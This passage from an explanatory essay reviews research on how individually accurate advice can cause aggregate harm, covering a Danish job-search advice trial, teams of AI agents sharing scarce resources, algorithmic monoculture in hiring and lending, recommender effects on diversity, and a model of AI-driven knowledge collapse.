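- The vacancy group saw how many jobs were open within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had listed.
- A third group saw both.
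- The control group saw only general information about the website.

The share of people who got advice also varied at random across municipalities. In 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities nobody got advice, in 44 each person had a 60 percent chance of getting it, and in the other 44 each had a 90 percent chance. Since people also look for work outside their own municipality, the researchers calculated the share advised across each municipality and its neighbours, which ranged from 10 to 91 percent. They then used official records to follow everyone's hours and earnings for a year, ending just before the first Covid-19 lockdown.

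The effect of the advice depended on how many job seekers in an area got it. Where fewer than half did, the recommendation and vacancy groups' hours and earnings were 8.5 to 9.5 percent higher than the control group's. Where more than three quarters did, the gain vanished. Across all areas, the vacancy group earned 1.9 percent more than the control group over the year, and the other two groups earned about the same as the controls, so a simple comparison of advised and unadvised people would have suggested that the advice hardly mattered.

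The next table adds up the trial's estimates for earnings over the year, in Danish kroner. Each figure is a difference from the earnings of unadvised people in areas where fewer than half got advice. Average earnings were 146,214 kroner, or about €19,600.

| Share advised in the area | No advice | Recommendations | Vacancy counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 0 | +12,746 | +12,374 | +11,415 |
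| 50 to 75% | +3,293 | +4,506 | +6,278 | +3,356 |
| Over 75% | +2,993 | +979 | +2,260 | +2,126 |

People who got no advice were not hurt. They may even have gained a little where more people got advice, although that could be chance. This is unusual, because studies have found that some traditional job-search programmes helped participants at everyone else's expense.

### How firm the Danish result is

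The trial's main strength is that chance determined both who got advice and how many others nearby got it. However, only 10,746 participants lived in areas where fewer than half were advised, so the largest gains come from a small part of the sample. The researchers also checked people who had been unemployed in the same areas a year earlier. Those people had earned 4,617 kroner less in the areas that would later get the most advice than in the areas that would get the least. That difference could be chance, but it is more than a third as large as the drop in the recommendation group's earnings from the least-advised to the most-advised areas.

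The explanation is less certain than the pattern. Altmann and colleagues attribute the lost gain to crowding, in which people with similar profiles got similar advice and applied for the same jobs. They measured competition as applications per vacancy in the occupations people applied to. Where few people got advice, advised people applied to less crowded occupations than unadvised people did. This advantage disappeared as the share of people advised rose, but mostly because competition fell sharply for unadvised people. It rose only slightly for advised people, by an amount that could be chance. The measure covers whole occupations and only three quarters of the sample, so it may have missed crowding for particular vacancies.

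The large effects on earnings are also surprising, because the advice barely changed the applications that people recorded. The recommendation group sent 27.1 percent of its applications to recommended occupations, compared with 26.5 percent in the control group. People may have changed their search in ways these records don't capture.

Altmann and colleagues (2023) kept the same headline figures in a revised version. In a summary for IZA, a labour economics institute, the same researchers put the gain in areas with little advice at "more than 5%", without explaining the lower number. They also report that the gain vanished where more than three quarters got advice. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* does not seem to have a journal version yet. Its entry in IDEAS, an economics bibliography, lists only the 2022 discussion paper, although the entry is recent enough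 to include works from 2026 that cite it.

A later trial suggests that such advice can help. In *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, Belot, de Koning and colleagues (2025) suggested alternative occupations to people looking for work in occupations with few vacancies. After 18 months, their employment, hours and income were 5 to 6 percent higher than those of similar people who got no suggestions. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if every job seeker got suggestions, which the Danish researchers set out to measure.

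### Is a cancelled benefit a harm?

In the areas with the most advice, advised people earned about as much as unadvised people did in the areas with the least advice. The programme therefore did no measurable harm relative to W(0).

A comparison with a smaller programme is less favourable. Altmann and colleagues also estimated straight lines for how each group's earnings changed with the share advised. Combining these lines, with equal numbers in the three advised groups, gives the average gain per job seeker, advised or not, when a share p gets advice:

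W(p) − W(0) = 25,278p − 24,139p² kroner.

The average job seeker gains about 2,300 kroner a year when 10 percent of job seekers get advice, 6,600 when 50 percent do and 3,200 when 90 percent do. The gain is largest when about 52 percent get advice. On these estimates, extending the advice from 50 to 90 percent of job seekers would cost the average job seeker 3,400 kroner a year, or 2.3 percent of average earnings.

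That meets the third condition for aggregate harm, a loss against a named baseline, but the same estimates imply that the second condition holds only while the share advised is below about 72 percent, because only then do advised people earn more than unadvised people. Above that share, a job seeker would do at least as well by ignoring the advice, whereas the lane stays faster even when all the commuters are in it. All four conditions can hold only between about 52 and 72 percent, where advice still raises earnings for each person who follows it but extending it to more people lowers the total. Over that range the loss is about 900 kroner per job seeker, too small for the trial to distinguish from zero.

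The first condition is also uncertain. The vacancy counts were facts, but the recommendations were based on common past moves, and nobody checked whether they suited each person. The trial is strong evidence that advice loses value as more people receive it, but much weaker evidence that such advice leaves a group worse off.

The finding still matters to an employment agency, because a small pilot would have shown a gain of almost a tenth, and most of that gain would have disappeared once the agency offered the advice to everyone. Job seekers can't easily correct for this, because the panel doesn't show how many others have seen the same suggestion.

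### AI agents that share a budget or a calendar

People increasingly delegate such choices to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served one user with a single agent that served all the users. It tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios across four settings where users shared something scarce. In all four settings, the teams did worse for the group than the single agent, even when the teams' agents could message each other.

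In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the total value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent scored 64 percent and the team 30 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32 and 12 percent. In another setting, agents competed for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each booking meant moving a routine patient. When patients' details arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the routine one in 70 percent of cases, while the single agent did so in 85 percent.

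These results resemble aggregate harm because each agent worked for its own user and the group lost, but many of the agents served their own users badly. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, and a user gains nothing by relying on an idle agent. At the clinic, for 80 percent of the patients in those cases whom the Opus 5 team failed to give an appointment in time, by the end some agent had all the facts that made the case urgent.

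Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers such as relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. Agents that served their own patients better also made the group better off, unlike in the Braess example, where telling each driver about a faster route makes the group worse off.

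*Worse Together* gave its agents no forecasting tasks and did not measure whether their predictions were accurate, so it is evidence of failed coordination, as is the experiment in which AI agents crowded onto one road after a false warning. Such failures can occur whether or not anyone predicts anything correctly. Better agents may be enough to fix them, but would not help the drivers in the Braess example, who are already following correct advice.

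## Many decision-makers using one predictor

In the Danish trial, job seekers seem to have got in one another's way because they received similar advice. The same can happen to employers who rank applicants with the same software. When many decision-makers rely on the same predictor, which is called monoculture, their choices and errors coincide. This may cause two separate problems: employers as a group may hire weaker staff, and the same applicants may be turned down everywhere. The case for the first rests on a theorem, while records from a screening company give some support for the second.

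### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a vendor's algorithm. The two human rankings are equally accurate and independent of each other. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

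If the firms share a list, the firm that hires second always gets the list's second choice. If it has its own list, it gets its own first choice whenever the two lists disagree about who is best. The theorem requires two conditions, which make having separate lists valuable. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that a ranking π puts first and second.

- **Preference for the first position.** If π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, then E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. In words, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice, even when an equally good ranking puts someone else first.
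- **Preference for weaker competition.** Let π and τ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let σ be an independent and more accurate one. Let π(−σ) be the value of the highest candidate on π once σ's first choice has gone. Then E[π(−σ)] < E[π(−τ)]. In words, the firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

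If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both firms use it, the total value of the people hired is lower than if both used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human evaluator. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm prefers its own human evaluator, because of the preference for the first position. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each gets the same expected value as it would by using a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. Because of the preference for weaker competition, this is less than each would get if both used human evaluators. A very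 slight further improvement makes the algorithm the better choice but is too small to make up that difference.

### Three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1

The Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, always meets both conditions. It makes the probability of a ranking proportional to dᵏ, where k is the number of pairs in the wrong order and d is the dispersion, a number between 0 and 1. A lower dispersion means a more accurate ranking.

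Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1, and each human evaluator has a dispersion of 0.5. The correct ranking has a weight of 1, the two rankings with one wrong pair have 0.5 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 0.25 each, and the reversed ranking has 0.125. The weights add up to 2.625, so an evaluator gets the whole order right 38 percent of the time and puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time. The algorithm, with a dispersion of 0.46, puts the best candidate first 60 percent of the time. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

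| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a human evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.236 | 2.277 |
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 2.229 | 2.241 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and hire people worth 4.472 in total. With two human evaluators, the total would be 4.483.

The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 2.429 to 2.472 but lowers that of the second from 2.054 to 2.000. On a shared list of these three candidates, the best and the worst are equally likely to come second, so the second hire is worth 2 on average however accurate the list is. With two human evaluators, the firm that hires second has its own evaluation and may spot a good candidate whom the other firm missed.

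The loss is only 0.011, or a quarter of one percent. A loss occurs only if the algorithm's dispersion is between about 0.450 and 0.468, and it stays under half a percent throughout that range. Above that range, the algorithm isn't accurate enough for both firms to want it. Below that range, its greater accuracy outweighs the lost independence. If the shared ranking is perfect, the firms hire the two best candidates, and the total is 5, the highest possible.

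The harm in this example depends on the algorithm's errors, so a good enough algorithm removes it, whereas the commuters in the narrow lane lost time even though the forecasts were correct. This example has individual gain, a loss against a stated baseline and an interaction between the firms. But it meets the accuracy condition only weakly, because the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative but still puts the wrong candidate first 40 percent of the time.

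### How large the loss can be

Other assumptions give different results. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, where the errors follow a bell curve, the shared algorithm lowers the total by about 4 percent. Candidates' values there are centred on zero because some people cost more in wages than they produce, and this centring makes any loss a larger share of the total. Under the Mallows model with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551.

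The effect can also disappear or reverse. In the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, the second choice on a shared list is as good on average as the first choice on a fresh list of the people who remain, so monoculture makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another common type of error, a firm that hires second does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. The theorem therefore shows that the harm is possible under some standard models of ranking errors, but not which model describes real recruiters.

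*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the people hired in equilibrium are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of rankings. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. For the three candidates, the total is highest, at 4.505, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator. The equilibrium total of 4.472 is less than one percent below that.

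The proof divides the people hired under the best arrangement into those whom a firm earlier in the queue would already have hired in equilibrium and those who would still be available. If the first group accounts for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half, since it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes. Any firm could try to get its share by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

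In an extreme case, the choice of list can reduce the total value of firms' hires by about half. Suppose 100 firms are hiring from a vast pool with one star, one candidate who is almost as good, and many others who would add no value. One shared list always puts the star first and ranks everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates somewhere in the top hundred. If all the firms used the second list, they would hire both good candidates, but if they all use the first, they hire the star and 99 people who will almost certainly add no value. Each firm then has a 1 percent chance of picking first and getting the star. A firm that switched to the second list alone would have about the same chance of getting the other good candidate, who is worth slightly less, so no firm switches.

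The guarantee of at least 50 percent of the best total requires that no candidate is worth less than zero and that, for any two candidates and any two places on a list, the correct order is at least as likely as the reverse. Biased rankings can break the second condition. If the wrong order can be up to 1.25 times as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls to 39 percent. If the bias is unlimited, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The 50 percent guarantee offers some reassurance about catastrophes, but it still permits a very large loss, up to half of the best total.

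### Better data and worse predictions

Companies can also converge on the same predictions without sharing a supplier. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that compete for users by making predictions about them. Better data make each company's best possible predictor more accurate, but can leave more users without a correct prediction from any company.

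Their simplest example could describe three music apps. 60 percent of users want rock and 40 percent want jazz, and each user picks an app that plays what they want. At first the apps have no data on individual users, so each has to play the same music to everyone. Two apps play rock and split the rock fans, with 30 percent of users each. The third plays jazz and gets the other 40 percent. Switching to rock would cut its share to a third, because the three apps would then split all the users equally. Each app plays the wrong music for at least 40 percent of people, but every user can find an app that suits them.

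Now the apps learn each user's age group. In the younger half, 60 percent want jazz and 40 percent want rock. In the older half, 80 percent want rock and 20 percent want jazz. The lowest error that a single app could achieve, known as the Bayes risk, falls from 40 to 30 percent. The younger users can still find both kinds of music. But an app that played jazz to the older users would win only 20 percent of them, compared with a third if it played rock like the others. All three therefore play rock to them, and the share of all users who get the wrong music rises from zero to 10 percent, all of them older jazz fans.

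More generally, let m be the number of equally popular companies and α(x) the share of group x that wants the less popular of two options. Leaving aside exact ties, the share of all users who get a wrong prediction is

E[α(x) · 1{α(x) < 1/m}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A minority gets what it wants only if it is large enough to be worth a company's while. With three companies and a single group, a minority of 34 percent is served and one of 33 percent is not. As the data improve, the error therefore jumps from zero to a third before falling again, and perfect data would bring it back to zero. With two equally popular companies, none of this happens, because a minority is never larger than half.

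The result depends heavily on users being able to tell which company is right about them. The apps with no information about their users did so well only because those users knew what they wanted. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where users sometimes chose the wrong company. They also found it in simulated competition on a standard set of photographs, where image features from some of the better neural networks led to more errors across users. None of these results come from a real market. The effect also doesn't meet the definition of aggregate harm used so far, because the older jazz fans get wrong predictions. But it shows that a company's own accuracy figures can improve while predictions become less accurate for users across the market.

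### The case for pooling

Raghavan later defended monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026). They accept that firms with separate rankings bring more information to the market, but argue that this advantage is smaller than the models imply, because separate evaluators also make similar mistakes. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They also argue that competition should limit the damage, since a firm can hire any good people it finds whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

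Their most important point is that a single algorithm can combine all the separate ones. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm's estimate was the candidate's true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulations compared a separate estimate for each firm, one shared estimate of the same accuracy, and a shared average of all the firms' estimates. The shared average led to the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates and then, further behind, by the single shared estimate. The order was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once.

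The same idea applies to the three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1. If a vendor pooled the two human rankings optimally and gave both firms the result, the total would again be 4.483. Pooling the algorithm's ranking as well would give at least 4.505, because the vendor could copy the firms' choices from the best arrangement. On this view, the problem with an ordinary shared algorithm is the information it leaves out, and firms lose nothing by sharing a ranking that contains everything they know.

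That may be hard to achieve. Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every firm's hiring managers for their opinions might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. They also consider a more serious objection, that a shared algorithm may never correct an error about a candidate. If an unlucky early result gives a good candidate a low score, no firm hires that person and the score never improves. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that started with separate information made better choices over time than firms that started with the same limited information. An ensemble again did better than both. The objection is also weaker because real platforms deliberately show some lower-ranked options to learn about them.

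### The same applicants rejected everywhere

Total hiring quality does not measure who gets left out. In the example with three candidates and two jobs, one person is unemployed whichever rankings the firms use. Hedden and Raghavan argue more generally that, with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as separate ones do. An applicant rejected by one firm may be the next firm's first choice among those who remain.

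This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it doesn't settle whether the same people repeatedly lose out. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would update its rankings as people gain experience, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Both points are right in principle, but we would need data to know how often the same people are repeatedly rejected.

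The best data come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses its records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings. Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the company reuses their results if they apply for another job within 330 days. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models advised against 42 percent of applications on average. The paper counts these as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, more than employers could have read.

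Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all of them. If every position had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4 percent of them, or about 21, were rejected every time, compared with about one in 6,000 on the same rough assumption. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. About 84 percent of all applicants applied only once through pymetrics, so they could not have experienced repeated rejection in these data.

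Although 42 models served more than one employer, applicants rarely applied to two employers that shared a model. Most of the repeated rejection therefore came from different models that evaluated the same game results similarly.

The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, and obtained results for 939 people. Even the person with the fewest positive recommendations got 52. But people can't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a random selection of related positions, applicants needed to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

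It is less clear how much of this the shared vendor caused. Good recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate shared errors from shared correct judgements. They point to an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as expected by chance. But the economists had designed the applications to be similarly appealing, so employers had few real differences in quality to agree on. The contrast suggests that pymetrics made repeated rejection more common than it would have been with human screening, but can't establish it.

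The study also doesn't test Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. A test would require knowing how well the people hired performed on the job, and how well those hired without the shared vendor would have performed.

### Who gains when employers agree

Using different vendors may not make decisions much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 20 language models from five companies to score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models also made similar mistakes. On one large set of multiple-choice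 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

In another simulation, each of 30 firms had one job to fill, so the number of people hired was always the same. When all the firms used the same model, they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters considered best than when they used different models. The firms did best with the latest model from each developer. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

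Successful applicants did best when all the firms used one model, because anyone wanted by one firm was wanted by all of them and could choose their favourite. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when the firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when the firms chose at random. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier and nobody was hired, but the result fits the theory. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds that closer agreement between decision-makers makes the outcome more efficient for candidates. It warns that inequality can grow if decision-makers agree more about one group than about another.

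A change that lowers the total value of hires to employers can therefore raise the welfare of the people they hire. Whether monoculture lowers social welfare depends on whether W includes only benefits to employers, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, or also benefits to applicants.

Lending raises the same questions, but the number of loans may be less fixed than the number of jobs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses applications to several banks as an example of repeated rejection, and proposes judging models by how often they all fail the same person. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 10 percent of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, all five refuse one good borrower in 100,000, but if they share a model, they all refuse one in ten. Hedden and Raghavan reply that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend, so a refusal frees money for someone else.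 That is plausible when banks are short of funds. But if a bank lends to everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold, wrongly refusing one borrower doesn't lead it to lend to another, so a shared error reduces the total number of good loans as well as changing who gets them.

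## Effects on variety and on shared knowledge

When employers share a hiring model, rejected applicants notice right away. Other effects of good advice build up slowly, because the advice gradually depletes a shared resource. A jazz label survives only if enough people buy jazz, and a programmer can look up a fix online only if someone else has posted it. Researchers have studied the loss of variety with simulations and field experiments. The argument about shared knowledge rests mainly on a mathematical model from 2026.

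### One reader's variety and everyone's

Individual diversity is how widely one person's choices are spread. Collective diversity is how evenly a group's choices are spread over everything on offer. The Gini coefficient is a common measure of both. It rises as diversity falls, from 0 when every item is chosen equally often to nearly 1 when a single item gets almost all the choices.

Suppose five readers each read four books a year, all by one favourite author. A recommender then recommends authors A and B to all five, correctly predicting that they would enjoy them too.

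| Reader | Books before | Books after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 by A | 2 by A, 2 by B |
| 2 | 4 by B | 2 by A, 2 by B |
| 3 | 4 by C | 2 by A, 1 by B, 1 by C |
| 4 | 4 by D | 2 by A, 1 by B, 1 by D |
| 5 | 4 by E | 2 by A, 1 by B, 1 by E |
| All five | 4 by each author | 10 by A, 7 by B, 1 each by C, D and E |

Everyone now reads two or three authors instead of one. The average individual Gini coefficient across the five authors has fallen from 0.80 to 0.54, so individual diversity has risen. The collective coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.48 because 17 of the 20 books are now by the same two authors, so collective diversity has fallen.

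*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) showed that recommenders can introduce each person to new products but often push similar people toward the same ones. The result depends on the recommender's design, so a shop can partly choose how concentrated its sales become.

### Simulated shoppers

Later researchers added the feedback loop, in which people's choices become the data for the next round of training. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared several recommenders with an ideal one that had perfect information about how much each user would enjoy each item. Even under the ideal recommender, users with similar tastes chose many of the same items. Recommenders trained only once temporarily raised this overlap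 slightly above the level under the ideal recommender. Retraining the recommenders every round on choices they had already influenced made the overlap keep growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment.

Users whose enjoyment fell furthest short of the ideal tended to have the most excess overlap. This suggests that the system predicted poorly for people with unusual tastes, which is an individual harm. The simulation also left little room for recommendations to help, because users already knew about 98 percent of each item's value to them.

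Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of shopping, starting from real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. For each simulated purchase, a customer either picked from a list of 20 recommended categories or chose independently from a mix of popular, familiar and new ones. The adoption rate was the probability of using the list. The simulation retrained the recommenders every month.

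As adoption rose from 0 to 100 percent, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the recommender. The collective coefficient rose for nearly all of them, by up to 28 percent. LightGCN produced the largest rise. It ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, and it more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. The exception was NeuMF, which left collective diversity about the same at full adoption as at zero. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in the test and raised individual diversity the most.

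That exception matters because this kind of aggregate harm requires accurate predictions. A list of the same 20 bestsellers for everyone is barely personalized, and the simulation did not measure whether customers were happier with their purchases. The results show that some recommenders concentrate demand, but they do not establish that a recommender must do so if it is accurate.

The individual measure also needs careful interpretation, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculated it only over the categories each customer had bought from. It measures how evenly purchases are spread among those categories, not how many categories there are. By this measure, the five readers had perfect individual diversity when each read a single author, and lost some of it when they started reading other authors.

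### Variety over time

Most of the same researchers reconsidered their result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. On Amazon, comparing adoption rates at the end of the two years gave much the same result as before. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient was 0.71 at no adoption and 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm, individual diversity was clearly higher at high adoption rates, while collective diversity changed little.

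When the researchers followed each simulation from month to month, individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate and in both datasets. It started higher when adoption was higher, but still declined. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory".

That goes too far, because the two comparisons measure different things. Suppose the average individual Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.60 over two years without a recommender, and from 0.30 to 0.50 with one. People with the recommender have less varied habits than when they started, but more varied habits than they would have had without it. The second comparison measures the recommender's effect. The paradox therefore holds as a claim about what recommenders change, but it doesn't mean that people's habits will broaden over time.

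Recommendations also cannot be the whole cause of the decline, since it occurred even when the adoption rate was zero. Part of the decline may come from the measure. A customer who has bought coffee, socks and a book once each has a coefficient of 0. If the same customer later buys coffee nine more times, the coefficient rises to 0.5, though they have not given up anything.

### Experiments on a shop and a music service

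In field experiments, researchers can observe how people choose instead of guessing. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with more than a million users and about 82,000 products. Total sales were less diverse when customers saw recommendations based on what similar customers had bought or viewed than when they saw no recommendations. According to the 2025 simulation paper, individual diversity rose in the experiment, as Fleder and Hosanagar had said it could.

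*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at Spotify in which one group of users got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while the other got the most popular podcasts among people of similar age and background. The personalised recommendations led people to play more podcasts. They also made each person's listening less varied while increasing variety across the group. The effect also reached parts of the app outside the experiment.

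The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with a list of hits. If everyone sees the same hits, almost any personal list will spread the group's listening more widely. A company can therefore truthfully say that personalisation increases collective diversity, even if its recommendations reduce diversity compared with offering none.

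### When less variety is a harm

None of these measures shows that anyone is worse off. Chaney and colleagues say that more similar behaviour is not bad in itself, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. If a recommender helps everyone find the best dictionary, sales become more concentrated and readers benefit. The publishers of worse dictionaries lose money, but that is mostly a transfer to the publisher of the best one.

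A loss of variety becomes an aggregate harm if it removes options that people still want. Suppose 1,200 jazz fans each buy one album a year from a small label, which needs to sell 1,000 a year to survive. Each jazz album is worth 10 to a fan, so buying jazz every year gives each fan 40 over four years. A recommender then correctly finds each fan a pop album worth 11 in three years out of four, and recommends jazz in the fourth. Each fan would get 43 if the label survived, but only about 300 fans buy jazz in any given year, so it closes. If the best alternative in the fourth year is worth 4, each fan ends up with 37.

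Every recommendation was right, and no single fan could have saved the label by ignoring theirs. The example meets all four conditions for an aggregate harm, but it assumes that the label has fixed costs and that nobody else steps in to sell jazz. The simulations kept supply independent of demand, so they could not show such a loss, and the sales and listening experiments did not measure it. A similar question arises on social media, where a feed can change what people post.

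### How good advice can shrink shared knowledge

People often produce knowledge unintentionally while solving their own problems. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI solves those problems for them.

A good decision in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand diseases in general and know the facts about a particular patient. The model represents these as two numbers to estimate, one that is the same for everyone and one that is personal. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both estimates are within one unit of the truth, so knowing one number exactly doesn't make up for a bad estimate of the other.

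Precision measures the quality of each estimate and equals 1 divided by the square of the typical error. A precision of 1 means a typical error of one unit, and a precision of 4 means half a unit. X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of a person's own knowledge. The chance of success is G(X) × G(Y), where G(p) is the probability that an estimate with precision p is within one unit of the true value.

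People improve their personal knowledge by making an effort e, and AI advice adds its own precision τ. In slightly simplified notation,

Y = y₀ + e + τ,

where y₀ is what people know without trying. Effort also produces a little general knowledge, as when a programmer who fixes a bug posts the solution. The community pools these contributions, but general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Its precision in the next period, X′, is given by

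1/X′ = 1/(X + ke) + d,

where k measures how much the pooled effort adds and d how fast the world changes.

Each person adds too little to the shared stock of general knowledge to affect their own result, so people choose how much effort to make based only on how it directly benefits them. The better the AI, the less they gain from effort and the less effort they make. The AI's advice stays accurate, but the general knowledge needed to use it shrinks.

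The table below applies the model to invented numbers: y₀ = 0.5, k = 10, d = 0.25 and an effort cost of e²/2. Each row shows where the community settles in the long run. Welfare is the chance of success minus the effort cost.

| AI precision | Effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Personal part right | Both right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 86% | 62% | 53% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 42 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 0.63 |
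| 2 | 19 | 73% | 89% | 65% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 57% | 97% | 55% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1 | 42% | 99% | 42% | 0.42 |

Welfare rises at first because personal knowledge is the weak point, and moderately accurate advice improves it greatly. Later improvements add less because the advice is already nearly always right, while the loss of general knowledge does increasing harm. Welfare peaks at a precision of about 1.7 and falls below its level without AI at just under 5. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a single level of accuracy maximizes welfare under fairly general conditions, though in some cases that level is zero.

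Very accurate advice helps its first users most. If an AI with a precision of 6 arrives while general knowledge is still at its old level, 85 percent of decisions succeed in the first period, up from 53 percent before. The success rate falls to 61 percent by the fifth period, and from about the eleventh, people are worse off than if the AI had never existed. A short trial would show a large benefit but end before the later loss. At every stage, each person still does better by using the AI than by refusing it, so the harm is aggregate, and it falls mostly on people who come later.

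### From decline to collapse

The size of the decline depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 percent. In the table, the elasticity is 1, and general knowledge shrinks as AI improves but never disappears. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can collapse completely.

The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain a small stock of knowledge with the effort people actually make when the stock is small. When the stock shrinks to a tenth of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to about a tenth, which is enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort falls to about a thousandth, so the stock keeps shrinking toward zero.

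In the second case, a community that starts above a tipping point can keep its knowledge, while one that starts below it loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting level is high enough to prevent the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their model that everyone has the same elasticity, and they do not estimate its value.

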